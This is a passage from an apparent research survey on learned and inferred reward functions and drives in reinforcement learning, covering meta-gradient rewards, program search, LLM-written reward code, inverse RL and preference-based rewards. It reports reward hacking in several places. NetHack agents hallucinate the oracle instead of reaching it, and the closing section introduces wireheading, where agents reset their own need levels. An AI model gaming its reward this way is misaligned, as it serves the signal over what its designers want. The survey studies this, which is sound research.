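If the agent takes A, the term ∇_θ log π_θ is 0.5, so θ rises to 0.5 and the probability of A rises to 0.62. The first factor is then 0.47 and the second is 0.5, so η rises by their product, 0.235. The next time the agent takes A, it will receive 1.235 instead of 1. If the agent takes B, the task return is 0 and η stays the same.

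### What the gradient found in games and simulated robots

The researchers added their method to A2C, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, and tested it on 15 Atari games with five runs of 50 million steps each. The agent with the learned reward scored higher than plain A2C in all 15 games, and by more than ten percent in nine. It also scored higher than an agent that received a constant bonus for every step it stayed alive in 13 of the games.

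The comparison with plain A2C is somewhat unfair, though. For each game the researchers tried six values of λ and four values of another weight and reported the best result, but they ran plain A2C only with its default settings. Picking the best of up to 24 settings would raise the reported score even if the learned reward made no difference on average.

The tests on simulated robots are cleaner because the researchers did not tune anything for individual robots. They used PPO, another policy-gradient algorithm, on five walking and running tasks, and made the tasks harder by giving the task reward only every 20 steps. The learned reward improved performance on four tasks and reduced it on the fifth, which uses a four-legged robot called Ant.

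In another experiment, the policy received only the intrinsic reward, while the task reward went only to the network that learned the intrinsic reward. The robots did about as well as with both rewards on three of the five tasks, worse on one, and better on one. The learned reward therefore carried enough information about the task to replace the task reward in training the policy.

It is hard to say what that information was. Zheng, Oh and Singh ran the trained networks for another 100,000 steps on each game and plotted the average and spread of the intrinsic reward for each action. The spread was large for most actions, so the reward depended on the situation as well as the action. The plots don't show which situations produced higher rewards.

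### A reward that remembers the agent's life

The 2018 method measures a reward's effect through a single policy update, so it can easily miss a reward that helps only after hundreds of updates. It also learns the reward for one task, alongside one policy. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), Zheng, Oh and colleagues set out to learn a reward that would be useful to new agents over their whole lives.

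In their setup, a lifetime consists of many episodes. Each lifetime starts with a random policy and a task drawn from a distribution, and only the reward function carries over between lifetimes. The policy learns from the intrinsic reward alone. The outer goal is the discounted task reward over the whole lifetime, so a reward function can score well even if it makes the agent give up task reward in a few early episodes to learn something.

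The reward function is a recurrent network, so it has a memory. Its input is the agent's entire history, including past task rewards and the ends of episodes. Computing the exact gradient would require differentiating through thousands of policy updates. The researchers instead differentiate through only a fixed number of updates and use a second recurrent network to estimate the task reward over the rest of the agent's lifetime.

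They trained and tested the reward in small grid worlds:

| World | What the agent faces | What the learned reward encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | An invisible goal that stays in one place for a lifetime of 200 episodes | Visiting new places until the agent finds the goal, then going straight to it |
| Random ABC | Object A is worth −1 to 1, B −0.5 to 0 and C 0 to 0.5, fixed for each lifetime | Trying A and C, then returning to the better one, and avoiding B |
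| Key-Box | The same values, but in boxes that open only after the agent collects a key | Collecting the key first |
| Non-stationary ABC | A is worth 1 or −1 and C the opposite, and they swap every 250 episodes | Going to the better object, but less so just before a swap |

In Empty Rooms, the learned reward worked better than a standard novelty bonus, which kept drawing the agent to other places after it had found the goal. In Key-Box, agents that learned from the task reward alone never learned to open a box. In the last world, the learned reward turned negative a few episodes before each swap. This made the policy less certain, and the agent adapted faster when the values changed.

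Singh and colleagues had expected the reward to hold only general facts, but a reward with a memory can also hold facts about the current environment. In Random ABC, its weights contain the general fact that B is never worth visiting, while its memory records whether the current agent has already tried A. Replacing the recurrent network with one that saw only the current step sharply reduced performance.

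The learning curves leave out the many earlier lifetimes used to learn the reward. Agents with a novelty bonus had no earlier lifetimes to learn from, so a fairer comparison is with methods that carry over a policy. One of these, RL², trains a recurrent policy across many lifetimes. It did better than the learned reward at first because its agents already knew how to get around, but the agents with the learned reward eventually reached about the same level.

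The learned reward did better than RL² and MAML when the agent's body changed. When the researchers swapped left with right and up with down in Random ABC, new agents could still learn from the reward. RL² did poorly, as did MAML, which carries over a policy's starting weights. The reward also worked for agents with four additional diagonal moves. It carries over because it depends on how the agent's state changes, not on which action caused the change.

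The learned reward also worked for Q-learning agents, although the researchers had trained it with a different algorithm. Booth and colleagues found that the ranking of rewards changes from learner to learner, but the two results are compatible because a reward can be useful to two learners without being the best one for both. The evidence for transfer is also limited to a single small grid world.

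### Searching over curiosity programs

A learned network can usually process only the kind of input it was trained on. For example, a reward network for a grid world can't take a robot's joint angles as input. In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms* (2020), Alet, Schneider and colleagues searched over programs instead, because the same program can run on different kinds of input.

Their programs consist of building blocks such as neural networks, memory buffers and distance measures. Random network distillation, a known curiosity method, is one example. It feeds the agent's new state to two networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to match its output. The intrinsic reward is the difference between their outputs, which is large in unfamiliar states and shrinks as the agent returns to them. The program adapts its networks to the form of the state, whether an image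 or a list of numbers.

The search covered programs with at most seven operations. The researchers first removed duplicates by feeding the same fake data to pairs of programs and comparing the outputs. They also removed programs whose networks could reach a perfect score by ignoring their input. This left about 52,000 programs.

They scored programs by how many different squares an agent visited in a simple grid world. They trained a simple model to predict a program's score from the operations it contained, and usually tried the programs with the highest predicted scores first. The predictions were only moderately accurate, with a correlation of 0.54, but they let the researchers stop after 26,000 programs. The search took 13 GPU-days.

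The best program, FAST, has only five operations. It trains a network to predict the agent's last action from the state the agent has just reached. It then applies the network to the old and new states, and the reward is the difference between the two predictions. Since the network in effect learns to imitate the agent's policy, the agent is rewarded for moving between states where it would act differently.

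A separate search looked for a way to combine the intrinsic reward i with the task reward r. The winner among 2,500 candidates was

r̂ = [ (1 + i − t/T) · i + (t/T) · r ] / (1 + i)

where t is the agent's age in steps and T is the length of its life. At the start, r̂ equals i, so the agent follows its curiosity and ignores the task. By the end, if i is small, r̂ is close to r. The formula is a curiosity drive that fades with age, and a reader can check this by setting t to 0 and then to T.

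The programs transferred well. More than 90% of those that did significantly well in the grid world also did well at landing a simulated spacecraft and swinging up the acrobot. The researchers then tested the best 16 on two simulated robots and compared them with three published curiosity methods:

| Intrinsic reward | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant or random | −95.3 to −39.9 | 318.5 to 525.0 |
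| Found by search | 67.5 to 80.0 | 589.2 to 650.6 |
| Published methods | 67.4 to 98.8 | 627.7 to 692.6 |

The ranges show one standard deviation around the mean. The search matched human-designed methods on these robots but didn't beat them. With only two trials per program, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in either direction.

### Language models that write reward code

Random changes to a program usually break it. A language model can use the meaning of a variable's name, which neither Alet and colleagues' search nor the genetic programming of 2010 could do. *Eureka* (2023), by Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues, gives a language model a description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, and prompts it to write reward functions.

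The first attempts may not run or may work poorly. Eureka therefore samples a batch of reward functions, trains a policy with each, and scores the results with a fitness function, which is the outer goal. It then adds the best reward function and a summary of how training went to the prompt, and asks for another batch. After a set number of rounds, it returns the highest-scoring reward function.

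Eureka is one of several similar systems. *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) lists seven systems from 2023 and 2024 that write rewards or training curricula, and classes most of them as tested in simulation or games. The main drawback is having to train a policy for every candidate. *InterEvolve* (Xu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) notes that more recent searches over reward designs still have to do this, and proposes a way to avoid it.

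### Searching without retraining the robot

InterEvolve, which its creators describe in a preprint, uses a controller for a humanoid robot that doesn't change during the search. The controller takes a vector z as input, and different values of z produce different behaviours. To turn a reward program into a value of z, the system applies the program to about 50,000 stored states of the robot and a nearby object. It then computes

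z = proj( Σ_n w_n B(s_n) ), with w_n proportional to r_n · exp(κ · r_n)

Here r_n is the reward for stored state s_n, B is a learned representation of the state, and proj rescales the result. The constant κ, which Xu and colleagues call β, determines how strongly the system favours the states with the highest rewards. The robot recomputes z at every step, so a change to the program changes its behaviour immediately.

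InterEvolve's reward code therefore determines what the robot pursues for as long as the robot runs, whereas Eureka needs its reward code only while training the policy.

A program consists of one or more stages, each with its own reward and a condition for moving on. The program that the search selected for putting a box on a table and letting go has two:

| Stage | Reward | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
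| Carry and place | 1.460 · (box is high) · (hand contact) + 0.440 · (speed toward target) − 0.212 · (box speed) | Box is within 0.203 m of the target |
| Release | 1.578 · (1 − hand contact) − 0.310 · (box speed) − 1.961 · (robot speed) | The episode ends |

The condition that ends the first stage works somewhat like a set point, because carrying the box earns no more reward once it is close enough to its target. But no need grows back over time, so the program is closer to a plan than to hunger.

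The search has two loops. In the outer loop, a language model proposes several new program structures, based on the best program so far and a report on where it failed. A validator checks the code and rejects any program that breaks the rules, for example by reading a feature that isn't on a declared list. In the inner loop, a numerical optimiser called CMA-ES adjusts the constants. It repeatedly samples sets of constants, tests them in simulation and shifts its sampling toward the sets that did best.

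A separate verifier judges what the robot did. Its criteria stay fixed during the search, so the language model can't make the task easier by changing them. A new program replaces the current best only if it does better on a second set of starting positions by more than the normal variation between runs.

Xu and colleagues tested the system on eight types of task, including carrying a box, tipping it over and kicking it to a mark:

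| Reward program | Constants tuned? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | No | 8.0% |
| Written by a person | Yes | 18.0% |
| Language model's first attempt | No | 32.2% |
| Language model's first attempt | Yes | 34.6% |
| Revised by the language model | Yes | 86.5% |

Tuning the constants of the first attempt raised success by only 2.4 percentage points. But removing tuning from the full system lowered success from 86.5% to 51.6%. A good structure can look bad with the wrong constants, so a search that doesn't tune them may discard it. Restricting programs to a single stage lowered success to 44.7%.

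The table doesn't show that language models write better rewards than people do, because the language model could revise its programs after seeing the results, while only the constants changed in the human-written ones. The tests also covered a narrow range of starting positions, with the box within 12 degrees and 15 cm of its usual place. Xu and colleagues ran programs for kicking and pushing a box on a physical robot, but they present these as demonstrations and don't report a success rate.

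### Learned learning rules are not drives

Some of the researchers behind the gradient method have since developed methods that learn more than the reward. An early example, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, introduced a way to learn an entire update rule, including what the agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, did this on a much larger scale.

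According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the paper, the resulting rule outperformed earlier hand-designed rules on Atari games. It also worked in games not used in the search, and a version trained on more varied environments did even better. Oh and colleagues found that agents using the rule learn to predict events such as upcoming large rewards, as well as how random their own policy will be.

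Such a rule determines how an agent changes its policy and predictions in response to rewards, but it is not a drive, because the game still supplies the rewards. If the game rewarded something else, an agent with the same rule would learn to pursue that instead. The success of learned rules is evidence that this kind of search can scale up, but not that learned drives work at the same scale. The experiments on learned drives described above are much smaller.

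### What each method costs and leaves behind

| Method | Cost of the search | What it leaves | What people supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient within one lifetime (2018) | 50 million steps per Atari run, for each setting tried | A network | Task reward, network design, λ and step sizes |
| Gradient across lifetimes (2019) | Many lifetimes of up to 1,000 episodes | A recurrent network | Task reward and a distribution of related tasks |
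| Curiosity programs (2020) | 13 GPU-days | A program of at most seven operations | Building blocks, a measure of exploration and the learning algorithm |
| Eureka (2023) | Training one policy per candidate | Reward code | Task description, environment code and fitness function |
| InterEvolve (2026) | 2.1 GPU-hours and 0.23 million tokens per type of task | Staged reward code with tuned constants | Features, success criteria, controller and stored states |

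These costs are not directly comparable because the hardware and tasks differ and InterEvolve's figure leaves out training its controller. None of these studies compares a reward learned by gradient with a program found by search on the same task. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that comparisons are also rare in the neighbouring field of learned update rules.

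Gradient-based learning can adjust a whole network at once, but it requires a differentiable policy update and can't add a stage to a program or introduce a new variable. Program search can do both and needs only a score for each candidate, but it takes a lot of compute when each score requires a long training run.

Code is easier to inspect than a network, but it isn't always easy to understand. Three of Alet and colleagues' 16 best programs were variants of a design so obscure that the paper thanks a colleague for suggesting what it computes. FAST is simple to describe, but it contains a network that keeps learning, so a reader can't tell from the code alone how much reward the agent will get in a particular state.

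Variable names can also mislead. In InterEvolve, "hand contact" is exp(−5d), where d is the distance in metres between the hand and the object. A hand 2 cm from the box scores 0.90 without touching it.

The same code can also produce very different behaviour under different settings, so predicting what a reward program will make the robot do requires knowing the settings too. Xu and colleagues ran one fixed program on a task where the robot could use only its feet, and varied κ. The robot succeeded 0% of the time with κ = 0, 59.4% with κ = 10, and 28.1% with κ = 30. With κ at 10, raising the number of stored states from 100,000 to 200,000 lowered the success rate from 65.6% to 14.1%.

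People also choose which features a drive can depend on. If box weight isn't among them, no program can reward the robot for choosing a lighter box. In *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider reward code most practical in simulation or specially instrumented settings, because the necessary variables are often noisy or unavailable elsewhere.

Finally, someone has to define the outer goal, and small choices in that definition matter too. In InterEvolve's tests, a robot that stood still met 49.1% of the success criteria on average, because some of them only require it to stay upright or avoid doing something. Xu and colleagues therefore count an attempt as a success only if it meets every criterion. When nobody can write down such a measure but people can show what they want, the drive has to be inferred from their behaviour.

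## Inferring drives from behaviour and feedback

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain recorded behaviour, usually an expert's, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning produces behaviour from a given reward. Other methods start from judgements, such as a caregiver's approval or a language model's assessment of events in a game. None of these methods has an outer goal to score candidate rewards against, so each needs another way to choose between them.

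### The reward behind an expert's behaviour

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, give the classical objective as

max_r min_π [ J(π_E, r) − J(π, r) ]

Here J(π, r) is the expected total reward of policy π under the reward function r, and π_E is the expert's policy. For each candidate r, the inner minimum selects the policy with the highest expected reward. The expert's own policy is one of the options, so the minimum difference never exceeds zero, and it equals zero only if no policy beats the expert's under r.

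In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (Starace and Soule, 2026) restates their result that infinitely many reward functions produce the same optimal policies, so behaviour can't single out one of them. A reward of zero everywhere is also consistent with any behaviour, because all policies then score equally.

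Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that adding a constant to a reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, does not change which behaviour is best. (Adding a constant can matter if the agent's actions affect how long it lives.) Watching an optimal agent in enough different worlds resolves another part of the ambiguity. For example, if a mouse's water and nest are at the same end of a corridor, running there fits thirst and a wish to go home equally well, but moving the nest lets an observer tell the two apart.

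### Weights and levels that cancel out

Needs add an ambiguity that observing more choices cannot resolve. Suppose an agent has needs for food and water and always serves the one with the larger product of weight and level, w·h. An observer sees the choices but not w or h, so they cannot tell whether the agent served a need because its weight was large or because its level was high.

| | Food, before eating | Food, after eating | Water |
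|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent, w·h | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 | 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Food weight doubled, food level halved | 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |

Both agents eat and then drink. In general, multiplying one need's weight by any positive number c and dividing its level, growth rate, relief and upper limit by c leaves every product w·h and every choice unchanged at every moment. With the quadratic drive w·h² from the one-need example, halving the level requires four times the weight.

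Multiplying all the weights by the same number also leaves the agent's choices unchanged. If the agent makes random errors, and the observer knows how their frequency depends on the gap between the two products of weight and level, the error rate helps the observer estimate the scale of the weights, because larger weights widen the gap and lead to fewer errors. The observer still can't separate a need's weight from its level, because raising one and lowering the other in proportion leaves the gap unchanged.

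An outside measurement can set the scale. If a researcher knows how many hours the animal has gone without food and without water, and assumes that each level rises in proportion to those hours, the point at which the animal switches between eating and drinking gives the ratio of the weights per hour. Without such a measurement, an inferred weight is meaningful only together with the level it multiplies. If an engineer copied the food weight of 2 into the original agent without rescaling its levels, the agent would eat at a food level of 0.3, where the original would have gone to drink.

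### Rewards that change with a hidden need

A single fixed reward can't explain why a mouse runs to water, drinks and then leaves. An observer who models the reward as depending on a hidden need must jointly infer how the need changes and what the animal finds rewarding at each level of need.

In *Neural Networks With Motivation* (2021), Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues model the reward as μ·r, where r lists the amounts of various resources and μ lists the agent's current motivation for each. Rats normally avoid very salty food, so μ for salt might be −1. After a low-sodium diet they seek it out, and μ becomes +1. The agent's network takes μ as an input when it estimates the value of an action, so a change in needs can change behaviour at once, without new learning.

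They tested this in a 6 × 6 grid with four rooms, for water, food, sleep and play. The motivation μ for a room grows by 1 on every step the agent is away, up to a limit θ, and drops to zero when the agent enters. Stepping back and forth between two rooms gives a reward of 1 per step. With a high θ, a circuit of all four rooms averages 10/3 per step, because the agent receives 9 on arriving in each room, then 0, then 1. Networks that received μ as input found the best strategy for each θ. When the researchers hid μ from the network but still used it to compute the reward, only one of 41 networks learned the circuit.

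This reward differs from homeostatic reward because the agent gains reward when a need falls but loses none when it grows, so it does better by letting needs build up. In a variant with one "smoking" room, where θ was 10 instead of 1, the agent spent most of its time near that room.

Shuvaev and colleagues wrote the rules for the motivation μ by hand in these tests. In another test, a second network called the manager had to learn them. The agent travelled between ten cities and had to visit three targets, and its motivation for a target dropped to zero after a visit. The manager estimated these motivations and passed the estimates to the agent. The agent's routes were on average 3% longer than the shortest possible when it was given the true motivations, and 4% longer when it relied on a manager that had learned only from whether the agent's rewards were positive or negative. The manager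 only had to learn that a visited city stops being a target, which is far easier than inferring an animal's thirst from its movements.

### Fitting hidden goals to mice

Several later methods learn from recordings of mice that roamed a dark labyrinth with 127 locations for seven hours. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, a 2026 preprint by Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, describes how these methods differ. An early one lets the reward drift smoothly over time. Another switches between a few fixed rewards, or intentions, but the chance of a switch depends only on the current intention, so it can't represent thirst that builds up. A third adds recent history to the state, which requires much more computation because remembering two locations turns 127 states into 16,129.

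Sheng and colleagues use a recurrent network to summarise the history. Their method repeatedly estimates which intention produced each step and then refits the reward for each intention. The probability that intention k produced a step is proportional to

f_k · π_k(a | s)

where f_k is the network's estimate from the history so far, and π_k(a | s) is the probability that an agent with intention k would have taken the observed action.

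A simulation tested the method against a known answer. The simulated agent had a hidden frustration counter c, which rose by 1 each time the agent met a barrier. The agent gave up on its goal with probability min(0.15c, 0.9), and c then returned to zero. The inferred intention followed the counter and changed sharply after repeated encounters. The memoryless method predicted actions almost as well but recovered the values behind the "abandon" intention less accurately, so good predictions don't prove that a method has identified the motive correctly.

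In data from ten water-restricted mice, the method found three intentions, which the researchers named water, home and explore. They chose to look for three partly because the earlier study had reported three. The method's log-likelihood on held-out data was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for the method that adds history to the state. If these are averages per step, the typical probability assigned to the mouse's actual move was about 0.52 and 0.48, respectively.

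Researchers also have to name the drives they infer, because the data don't supply names. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) fitted two intentions to the behaviour of water-restricted mice in the same labyrinth and called them "thirsty" and "tired". The "tired" mice leave the water port, walk to the entrance and stay there, much like the behaviour Sheng and colleagues call "home". The animals might be tired, sated or looking for safety, and their route alone doesn't show which.

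*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) extends this work to continuous movement. Its method recovers a reward whose weights change over time, but the calculation is practical only for discrete states, so the researchers check the recovered rewards only in that case.

### Comparison with the ventral pallidum

Brain recordings offer evidence besides behaviour. Shuvaev and colleagues compared their model with the activity of 149 neurons they had recorded in the ventral pallidum, a region involved in motivation, in three mice. The mice heard tones that predicted a large or small drop of water, a long or short puff of air, or nothing. Water and air puffs came in separate blocks of trials, so the tone that predicted nothing occurred in both a good context and a bad one.

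Fifty-five of the neurons became more active when the mouse expected water and less active when it expected an air puff. Another 19 did the opposite, and 75 responded in the same direction to both. Baseline activity also differed between blocks, even on the identical "nothing" trials. The researchers then trained a recurrent network to predict future reward from the tone and a motivation input, which was +1 in water blocks and −1 in air-puff blocks. Its units formed similar groups, including two groups with opposite responses.

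The comparison of the network with the brain is too weak to support the claim in *Equipping artificial intelligence with motivation* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2021) that both solved the problem in the same way. The researchers supplied the network's motivation input instead of inferring it from the mice, and the input marked the type of block, not how thirsty the animal was. A network that has to predict both good and bad outcomes might well develop opposing units even if it has no needs.

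Other studies of the region also give reason for caution. Richard, Stout and colleagues (2018), in *Ventral pallidal encoding of reward-seeking behavior depends on the underlying associative structure*, found that the responses of many of these neurons in rats predicted how quickly the animal went for a reward when it had to act to get it, but not when the reward simply followed a cue, as in Shuvaev and colleagues' task. Soares-Cunha and Heinsbroek (2023), in *Ventral pallidal regulation of motivated behaviors and reinforcement*, review evidence for a complex mix of cell types in the region, so a division into two opposing groups is at best a simplification.

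### Preferences or mistakes

Most inverse methods assume that the agent acts optimally, or nearly optimally with random errors. But a mouse that turns into a side corridor on the way to water may have made a mistake or may have wanted to look around. People also make systematic errors, and a method that treats these as random noise will mistake some of them for preferences.

Armstrong and Mindermann state the problem exactly. They describe an agent by a reward R and a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy. The pair explains the agent's policy π if p(R) = π. For any policy and any reward whatsoever, some planner connects the two, so the policy alone rules out no reward. Three explanations always fit:

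| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | It wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 otherwise | It wants exactly what it does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 otherwise | It dislikes everything it does |

Any sensible explanation of a person's behaviour has an opposite that fits the same behaviour. If someone seems to want to be healthy and to plan fairly well, they could instead want to be ill and plan so badly that they make the same healthy choices.

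Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, fails here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Every valid pair yields π when the planner is applied to the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than π. The three explanations in the table take only a few extra lines of code once π is given, so they are close to the minimum. The mirror image adds only two minus signs, so it is almost as simple as the original.

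A sensible explanation of the agent's behaviour probably needs much more code. It has to specify, for example, how far an irrelevant number shifts the price a person will pay for chocolate, and why it shifts the price of wine less. Watching the agent in more worlds doesn't help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows the policy perfectly. The error can also lead to large losses. For any policy a machine adopts without knowing the reward, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the worst possible.

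The mirror-image result follows from a short proof, but the claim that sensible explanations are complex is only a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with psychological evidence. The results also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity, since someone could design a language, though a strange one, in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

There are several replies, and all of them add information or assumptions:

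- Armstrong and Mindermann themselves note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational. People must therefore share assumptions about likely goals and likely errors, and a machine could use them too.
- An observer can start from a nearly rational planner and let it adapt to the agent's systematic errors. Armstrong and Mindermann call an early attempt at this promising.
- Some apparent errors come from false beliefs. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) infers an animal's rewards together with its internal model of the world, on the assumption that the animal acts rationally given that model.
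- One could treat biases as the best use of limited mental resources in the environment where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this is extremely hard to do in practice and assumes that people's goals match evolution's.

The argument also covers only what can be learned from behaviour. A researcher can measure how dehydrated a mouse is, and an engineer who built an artificial agent can read its planning code. Knowing the planner rules out the mirror image, but the ordinary ambiguities of reward remain.

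### A test with known motivations

With people and animals, nobody can check an inferred motive against the true one. Starace and Soule avoided this problem by assigning the motives. They prompted a language model, Llama 3.1-8B, to explore a text-based dungeon with one of four motivations (wealth, safety, wanderlust or speed) and one of nine belief systems from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, which combine good, neutral or evil with lawful, neutral or chaotic. Other networks then learned to identify the motivation and belief system from records of play. After filtering, the data contained 10,338 episodes with about 1.2 million steps in total.

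| | Options | Chance | Best accuracy | Information recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 4 | 25% | 98–100% | 1.95 of 2.00 bits |
| Belief system | 9 | 11% | 34.0% | 0.52 of 3.17 bits |

Starace and Soule attribute the gap to how directly each shows in behaviour. An agent that wants wealth keeps picking up valuables, but an agent that helps a stranger may be kind, following a rule or hoping for a favour. Accuracy was highest for chaotic evil (59.4%) and lowest for lawful neutral (23.2%).

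The near-perfect result for motivation is less impressive because the task was made easier in several ways. The networks chose among four known motivations and had labelled examples of each, whereas inverse reinforcement learning must find a reward without labels. The researchers designed the dungeon's items to bring out the four motivations, and they kept only episodes that scored at least 0.7 out of 1 for consistency with the assigned profile. The records also included the agents' questions, and a question about what a sceptre is worth reveals the motive.

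The networks were less accurate on other models. When Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.3-70B played the same roles, the unchanged networks identified their motivations only 59% to 64% of the time. They still recognised wealth but mostly failed on safety. Accuracy on belief systems fell to between 11% and 22%. Networks retrained on each model might do better, but Starace and Soule did not test this.

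The motivations were also fixed instructions in a prompt, with no levels that rose or fell. The study therefore shows that an observer can sometimes tell which of a few distinct goals an agent has, but it doesn't test whether an observer can recover the weights, levels and set points of several competing needs.

### Reward programs from demonstrations

Sapora and colleagues' system, GRACE, infers a reward from demonstrations and writes it as Python code. Eureka, by contrast, needs a task description and a score for each trained policy. GRACE works in three phases:

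1. A language model reads states from expert demonstrations and from random behaviour, and writes a first set of reward programs.
2. An evolutionary search scores each program by how well it gives high values to expert states and low values to the others. The language model sees the states a program gets wrong and revises the code, and the search keeps the best programs.
3. An agent trains on the best program. Its behaviour joins the negative examples and may expose loopholes, which the next round of revisions can close.

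In BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with instructions such as opening a door of a certain colour, GRACE used eight demonstrations per task and skipped the third phase. The researchers compared it with GAIL, an older method that trains a network to tell expert behaviour from the agent's, and gave GAIL 2,000 demonstrations per task. They also trained agents on the true reward. The success rates include:

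| Task | True reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Pick up an object at a given location | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Place an object between others (new task) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Open the matching door (new task) | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Many tasks, one reward program | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.31 |

The comparison with GAIL is not quite even, because GAIL's network took images as input while GRACE's programs read a grid of numbers that identify each object. BabyAI episodes end on success, so the researchers counted only the last state of each demonstration as a positive example, which also gave GRACE's search a strong hint.

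GRACE's programs separated expert states from the rest perfectly on every BabyAI task, but this did not ensure that agents learned well from them. On the matching-door task, agents trained on GRACE's program succeeded less than half as often as those trained on the true reward. A program can recognise success without guiding the agent towards it. On another task, opening two doors, agents got stuck until the language model revised the reward so that it rose steadily along the expert's path.

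GRACE beat GAIL with 200 demonstrations on three of four simulated robots. On the fourth, a humanoid, GRACE scored about 5,900 at best, while GAIL scored 6,521. Sapora and colleagues suspect that language models struggle with the long lists of numbers that describe the humanoid's body. They also acknowledge that code is a poor fit for raw images.

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies to GRACE, which assumes that demonstrators want the states they reach. Sapora and colleagues credit its efficiency partly to the language model's prior knowledge. That knowledge plausibly includes which goals people tend to set, which is the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann's argument requires. The resulting programs describe tasks such as opening a door, and none includes a need that returns after being met.

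### Keeping a caregiver's approval in mind

Approval is more direct evidence than behaviour, because the caregiver judges the outcome and the learner doesn't have to guess what a demonstration was for. But approval stops when the caregiver leaves. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, study an agent that learns to predict the approval and then rewards itself:

U = R_e + P·R_s + (1 − P)·R_i

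R_e is the reward from the environment, and R_s is the reward from the caregiver. P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards. R_i comes from a network that learned, while the caregiver was present, to predict R_s from the agent's state and action.

The agent lives in a 5 × 5 grid with three obstacles. Each step forward reduces its reward by 0.045, and the caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 when it reaches a green square. After 6,000 episodes, the caregiver leaves. An ordinary agent soon stops going to the square, since moving now only reduces its reward. The agent with the internal model keeps going there and does as well as one whose caregiver stayed.

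An agent could also keep its habits by no longer learning, so testing it in a changed environment is more informative. After training with one obstacle, agents moved to grids with five. Those that kept learning from the internal model did significantly better than agents with a frozen policy. They did not perform significantly differently from agents that still had the caregiver, though ten runs per condition could have been too few to detect a modest difference. The internal reward can be useful where the old policy fails because predictions about whether a square deserves approval transfer more easily than a whole route.

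The internal model can also be wrong. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained it on a twelfth of the data, the agent's internal reward rose after the caregiver left while the number of green squares it reached fell. The agent had learned to move in loops that the model mistakenly rewarded.

In another version, the caregiver rewards the agent when a second agent reaches the green square, and the first agent has to move a boulder that blocks the way. The first agent kept helping after the caregiver left, including in new grids. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a real caregiver might give praise as soon as the boulder moves. Their agent would then learn that moving boulders is the goal, because its model doesn't distinguish approval of a means from approval of an end.

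### A language model's preferences as a reward

A language model can take the caregiver's place. *Motif*, a paper from the Quebec research institute Mila, describes a method of the same name for NetHack, a game in which the player explores a dungeon and fights monsters. Llama 2 compares pairs of short messages that describe events in the game and picks the one that seems better for the player. A second network learns a reward that matches these preferences, and an agent trains on that reward, alone or together with the game's own reward.

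The usual way to learn a reward from comparisons sets the probability of preferring message a to message b to

e^r(a) / ( e^r(a) + e^r(b) )

Adding the same constant to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons determine only the differences between rewards. In a game that ends when the player dies, whoever uses the reward still has to choose the constant, because a higher one makes staying alive worth more.

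Agents trained only on the language model's preferences got higher game scores than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both did better still. Mila's explanation is that the learned reward encourages survival, while agents trained only on the score rush down to levels where the monsters are too strong for them. Small changes to the language model's prompt produced agents that collected 106% more gold, descended 17% more often or killed 150% more monsters.

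GRACE's developers say that reward models of this kind are hard for people to interpret and often need many examples. The NetHack agents also showed a problem that readable code would not necessarily prevent. In one task, the agent had to get near the oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. Agents with only the task reward never found it. Agents that were also given the learned reward found hallucinogens and dreamed of the oracle instead of going there. Researchers at Mila call this misalignment by composition, because each reward leads to acceptable behaviour when an agent optimises it alone. Testing the two separately would therefore not have revealed the problem.

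## A worked case: four searched drives and a reset action

The NetHack agents that dreamed of the oracle had to find a loophole in the game. An agent with needs may have a more direct shortcut: changing the levels of those needs. Researchers call this wireheading, which means satisfying the internal signal directly instead of doing what the signal was meant to reward.

In two preprints from November 2026, Chase Metoyer of Northeastern University gave agents such a shortcut, first with a hand-written drive and then with a drive found by search. Metoyer knows of no earlier study that tests the same searched reward both on a new task and against tampering. No other group has yet repeated the experiments, which all use small grid worlds and a single learning algorithm, PPO.

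### A hand-written drive with a reset

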